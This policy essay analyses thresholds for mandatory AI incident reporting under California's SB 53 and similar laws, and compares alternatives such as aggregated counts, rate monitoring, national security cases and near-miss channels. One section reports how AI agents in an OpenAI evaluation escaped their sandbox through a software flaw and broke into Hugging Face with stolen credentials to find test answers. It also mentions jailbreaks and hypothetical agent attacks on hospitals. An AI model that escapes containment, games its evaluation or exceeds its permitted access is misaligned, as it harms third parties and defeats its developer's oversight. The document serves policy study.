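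Some incidents leave no evidence with any AI developer. Gomez and colleagues cite the Pravda and Doppelgänger influence campaign, which they link to Russian military intelligence. Intelligence services, journalists and media auditors detected it, but developers' systems showed no sign of it, so even the lowest reporting threshold for providers could not have triggered a report. Manipulation and psychological harm also lack a good severity scale, so an authority that received a report might not know how to rank it.

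### Checking the criticism of SB 53

The statute mostly supports the criticism of California's law, but two details need correcting. Gomez and colleagues write that a theft of model weights is reportable if it results in death, bodily injury or property damage. The California Legislature's text lists only death or bodily injury, as does the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Gomez and colleagues also cite a section from the law's chapter on whistleblowers, which may explain the difference, but the duty to report is in a separate chapter of the Business and Professions Code.

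Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and uses the model to steal $10 million from bank accounts. The statute wouldn't require a report of the stolen weights, because nobody was injured, but Gomez and colleagues' reading of it would. The law is therefore narrower than they describe, which strengthens their argument that it would miss thefts of weights.

SB 53 doesn't always require confirmed harm before an incident must be reported. A model's deception of its developer can be reportable before anyone is hurt. This exception rarely covers misuse, but it was central to the first prominent test of the law.

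### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. This was a control incident, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It is still a good test of a reporting threshold, because the developer had far better access to the evidence than in most cases of misuse.

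To measure how well the models could hack, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to an isolated environment. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents' only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in it and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and broke in with the help of stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

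Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that California, New York and Illinois arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the incident. The three states use the same four categories of reportable incidents.

| Category | The Hugging Face breach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of weights, leading to death or injury | No known injury | Not met |
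| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack that no person directed, but with damage far below $1 billion | Not met |
| Loss of control, leading to death or injury | The agents escaped, but nobody was hurt | Not met |
| Deception of the developer | The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions | Unclear |

The deception category has three conditions. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have done so, or may simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

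The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, while Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. The statute's wording supports their reading, because it excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking.

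Finally, the episode must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. One could reply that the agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on SB 53's list of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk. A developer, which makes the initial decision, could reasonably reach either conclusion.

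Arnold and Llerena argue that this reverses the purpose of reporting. A developer must know whether its model was deceptive, and how much more dangerous it is than expected, before it can tell whether a report is due. Governments want reports partly so they can investigate these questions.

California might not have learned much from a report. If OpenAI discovered its agents' role by 21 July, the 15-day deadline would have expired no later than 5 August, when the breach was already public. The state's form requires only brief information and wouldn't have covered how strong the isolation was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice or whether similar incidents had happened before. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to demand such details. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.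 It also reported the breach to the EU's AI Office.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong but that the work isn't finished, because AI keeps changing quickly.

The legal result would have been similar if a criminal had ordered the attack. The damage would still have been too small to qualify, and the deception category would have been even harder to apply to agents that followed their user's instructions. The attack would also have been harder for the provider to notice. The agents had started on OpenAI's research network, yet Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If a customer had been responsible, the provider would have had to find that customer's account among all the others.

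### Five alternatives and the over-reporting objection

Critics of the current thresholds have proposed or borrowed several alternatives. Each has to address the Frontier Model Forum's objection that broad triggers make useful reports harder to find and discourage voluntary sharing. The Forum also says that authorities need enough staff and clear procedures to handle the reports they expect.

The table applies each alternative to the criminals who extort a single hospital, assuming that the provider notices the activity and keeps the content.

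| Alternative | What leads to a report | Earliest stage in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| A list of events that always count | Any event on the list, even if nobody is hurt | None under Gomez and colleagues' list. Exploitation, if the list also included unauthorised access by an agent |
| Adding up related events, with lower numbers | Linked events that together pass a set number | Locking, if a long outage at one hospital is enough. Otherwise none |
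| Monitoring for abnormal rates | An unusual rise in a type of misuse | None, because one group rarely changes the total |
| A national security case | An event that weakens a safety claim the developer has made | Weaponisation, if the developer claimed that its safeguards would prevent such help |
| A separate channel for near misses | The provider's decision to share | Reconnaissance, if the provider recognises the purpose |

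### Events that always count

Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, countries have to report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox. They don't have to wait until it spreads. Gomez and colleagues propose immediate triggers for AI that work in much the same way:

- A model has provided expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
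- Someone has taken the weights of a model that could significantly help attackers once its safeguards are gone.
- An AI system has evaded its developer's control.

The first and third closely follow SB 53's list of dangerous conduct but don't require deaths or damage. All three can leave evidence on the developer's own systems, so a developer wouldn't need information from a victim. The third would have made the Hugging Face breach reportable without an argument about deception.

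The comparison with disease is limited because a laboratory can confirm smallpox with a test, but no test shows whether a person asking about a virus wants to build a weapon or a vaccine. Two companies could also read the same conversation and disagree about whether the help was at expert level. The trigger also wouldn't cover a user who clearly wants to poison people but gets only poor advice, as the ricin case may illustrate.

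The Forum's objection is weakest against a list this short, because thefts of weights and escapes should be rare, but it becomes stronger as lawmakers add events. The list doesn't cover ordinary extortion. A lawmaker could add "an agent has entered a computer system without permission", which would have covered GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that used Claude, once Anthropic confirmed the first break-in. But this trigger could also apply to authorised security tests, and it wouldn't cover criminals who get a program from a chat and run it themselves.

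Arnold and Llerena would accept reports on a much broader range of events, including unexpected ones, signs of advanced abilities in biology or cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security measures. They argue that a law can cover this range if each report is brief, and that lawmakers can keep narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. Brief reports are less work for companies, but an authority that receives 10,000 of them still has to find the important ones. Arnold and Llerena would partly address this by letting an agency adjust the rules, for instance by dropping a type of event once the agency understands it well.

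### Adding up related events

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for reporting computer failures and attacks at banks and other financial firms. Its criteria for a major incident include the number of clients affected, the length of an outage and the cost. Repeated incidents with the same cause can count as one major incident if they meet the criteria together. Gomez and colleagues drew on the financial industry's early experience with these thresholds when they designed their test.

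A similar rule for AI could change the result for the earlier campaign, in which one agent locks the computers of 200 hospitals within a week, costing each hospital $10 million. The next table shows when the campaign would pass three possible thresholds if the law counted the hospitals together and the agent attacked them at an even pace.

| Threshold | Hospital that passes it | Time since the first attack |
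|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion in losses | 101st | About three and a half days |
| More than $100 million in losses | 11th | About 8 hours |
| Five organisations entered without permission | 5th | About 3 hours |

A lower threshold gives earlier notice, but the two financial thresholds still depend on hospitals' estimates of costs such as computer downtime, which could take weeks. The provider can count break-ins without those estimates if the agent's records pass through its systems.

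Lawmakers can also set several thresholds, each requiring a different action. One confirmed break-in might go into a monthly report, while five might require a call within a day. This partly answers the over-reporting objection, because the recipient would know which reports to read first. Grouping related events also reduces the number of reports, since one report can cover 200 related break-ins. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of banned users would have averaged about 69 a month, few enough to fit in a single table.

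The difficulty is deciding which events belong together. Weak links between accounts can suggest a campaign that doesn't exist, but if a provider requires very strong evidence to link accounts, an attacker can stay below the threshold by spreading the work across them. A rule that penalised missed links would also push providers to examine their customers more closely. If the attacker uses several companies' models, each company may see only one or two break-ins unless someone combines their records.

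Combining companies' counts would test the Forum's argument about voluntary sharing. A company with two break-ins might not tell a rival with three if the total of five would start a reporting period for both. Lawmakers could avoid this by having the authority add up the figures from each company's regular reports, so that information from a rival never creates a new duty.

### Monitoring for abnormal rates

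Some misuse happens all the time. Gomez and Machado mention non-consensual deepfakes as a "standing" harm, for which reports of single cases may provide little information. They suggest deciding in advance what level is normal and how large a change should lead to escalation. This approach would also suit fraud.

Suppose a provider bans an average of 20 accounts a month for writing intrusion programs. If the cases are independent, the monthly count will have a standard deviation of about 4.5 (the square root of 20). A common rule is to react when a count exceeds the average by three standard deviations, which here means 34 accounts or more. Chance alone would produce such a month about once in 30 years.

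One group extorting one hospital would raise the number of bans from 20 to 21, which would not trigger a report. If a new jailbreak spread among criminals and led to 20 more bans, the total would reach 40 and the provider would have to report. This kind of threshold can therefore reveal a new method or a failing safeguard, but it does almost nothing to protect the first victim.

A change in detection can look the same as a change in misuse. If 40 accounts misuse the model each month and the provider catches half, it bans 20. If a better classifier then catches 90%, the provider bans 36 and passes the threshold, although misuse has not changed. The opposite error is worse, because if a classifier stops working, bans fall and misuse appears to have declined. Providers would have to report changes in their detection along with the counts, and the authority should ask about a sharp fall.

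The over-reporting objection is weak here because each provider might send one page of figures a month. The figures also contain no information about individual users. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic and aggregated reports for similar reasons, and add that anonymous reports would avoid punishing companies that look for problems. An authority would still need each provider's figures separately, because in a combined total a fall at one company could cancel out a rise at another.

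### Events that weaken a safety claim

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) starts with a national security case, which a developer would write before releasing a frontier model. The case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. For example, the developer might claim that the model can't help someone without cybersecurity training attack critical infrastructure, and could support this with a study in which beginners did no better with the model than without it.

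Afterwards, any event that weakens a claim in the case would be an incident. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, even if nobody had been harmed. Ortega's example is someone using the model for coaching on how to attack an electricity substation, which would contradict the claim about untrained users.

He argues that this is easier to apply than the OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly" lead to harm. Suppose a provider learns that someone will use its model to strengthen an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. The staff on duty may not know enough about water systems to judge what could plausibly follow. With a national security case, they would compare the event with claims experts had already written.

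Other dangerous industries already report events before anyone is hurt. In 2024, an American nuclear plant notified the regulator because a secondary containment facility hadn't worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of an imminent meltdown. Nuclear operators have between 1 and 24 hours to report, depending on severity. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours when a genetically engineered organism escapes, even if nobody becomes ill.

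These rules mostly concern failures of the operator's own equipment, and Ortega's test likewise works best when an AI provider uses it to report failures of its own safeguards. If a user gets past a safeguard and obtains a working intrusion program, the safeguard has failed, whatever the user wanted the program for. In the earlier example of 50 accounts that obtained such a program, 42 belonged to people who would never attack anyone. The provider could correctly report 50 safeguard failures without naming anyone, whereas a report accusing all 50 users would be wrong about 42 of them.

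Ortega illustrates the process with an invented attack on an electricity grid. A provider discovers that someone has used its model to prepare deceptive emails to the grid's employees. The provider had claimed in its national security case that the model's safeguards were robust against jailbreaks, so the event counts as an incident. Six hours later the provider calls the agency, which warns the grid before the attack and passes the attacker's network addresses to the police. Twenty days after the report, the agency starts an investigation. It finds a new jailbreak and requires all relevant providers to test their models against similar ones.

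The same could happen in the hospital case. Questions about the hospital's staff and suppliers wouldn't weaken any likely claim, so the reconnaissance would go unreported. The first report would come when the model produced the program, while the agency could still warn hospitals. If the model refused, the safeguard would have worked and the company would have nothing to report, even if the criminals had named the hospital and then turned to another company's model. A rule based on failed safeguards would therefore give the agency little information about determined attackers whom the safeguards stop.

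Ortega acknowledges that developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible. A company that promised nothing about extortion would have fewer incidents to report. He suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. More events would count as incidents under a broad claim, but it would also bring back some of the vagueness he criticises in the OECD's definition.

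He also leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop 99% of requests for intrusion programs, and users make 10,000 such requests a month. About 100 will succeed even if the claim is exactly right, so one success doesn't weaken it. If the developer instead claims that its safeguards are robust, the first success clearly weakens the claim, but a second success with the same jailbreak may not if the developer has already reported it. Without a rule on this, one company might send 100 reports and another none.

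The Forum could therefore object that the proposal is either too broad or too uncertain. Ortega replies that the work done before release would help companies sort events quickly and spare the agency from investigating false alarms, though this depends on the quality of the claims. The Forum also worries that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, but the initial notice he proposes would need only a brief account of what happened, its effects and the provider's response.

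Three further gaps especially affect misuse. Ortega doesn't say how actively a provider should look for incidents, so a provider that never searches would seldom trigger the 24-hour deadline. He leaves open how the proposal would apply to open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer seeing. The proposal also covers only publicly available models, so it would have excluded the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, at least for the unreleased model. He notes, however, that developers could write similar cases for internal use.

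### Separate channels for near misses

The Forum prefers to leave near misses to voluntary channels. There could be a great many of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another health care estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. If AI misuse followed a similar pattern, a single mandatory system covering both harmful events and near misses would mostly receive reports of events that caused no harm.

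The best-known example of a separate channel is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has revealed hazards that no other source had identified.

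An American programme for railways copied this design and was also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they considered it ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral operator were evidently not enough without the industry's support. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* suggests that AI may be closer to rail than to aviation in this respect, because developers compete intensely and may not want to reveal their weaknesses.

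Arnold and Llerena identify another reason for companies to stay silent, which is that a company that voluntarily describes an incident attracts more scrutiny than one that says nothing. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures by the time of the Hugging Face breach, though others may have had them too. Mandatory reporting would remove this disadvantage because every company would have to disclose the same kinds of events. This is the best reply to the Forum's claim that mandates discourage sharing, at least for near misses serious enough that a company would otherwise hide them.

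A near-miss channel could also accept reports from employees. American aviation has separate voluntary programmes for pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and others. An AI company's reviewer who disagreed with a decision not to refer an account could use such a channel, as some OpenAI staff might have wanted to before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But if names are removed from the reports so that people can learn from mistakes, the reports can't be used to direct police to a particular person.

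The same problem arises with the hospital. If the provider closes the criminals' accounts while they are still preparing, it can describe their method to a near-miss centre without naming anyone. Other providers might then recognise the method, perhaps months later. But if the criminals already had a working program, the report wouldn't help the hospital, and someone would have to warn it directly and quickly through a channel designed for response.

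Mandatory and voluntary systems can coexist, as in aviation, where airlines must report certain accidents and their employees can report lesser problems in confidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that systems rarely succeed at both learning from incidents and holding companies to account, because the threat of a fine discourages frank reports. It also cites evidence that accountability can work. Consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the requirement discouraged careless security. A voluntary channel for near misses would be unlikely to make a provider that rarely looks for misuse more careful.
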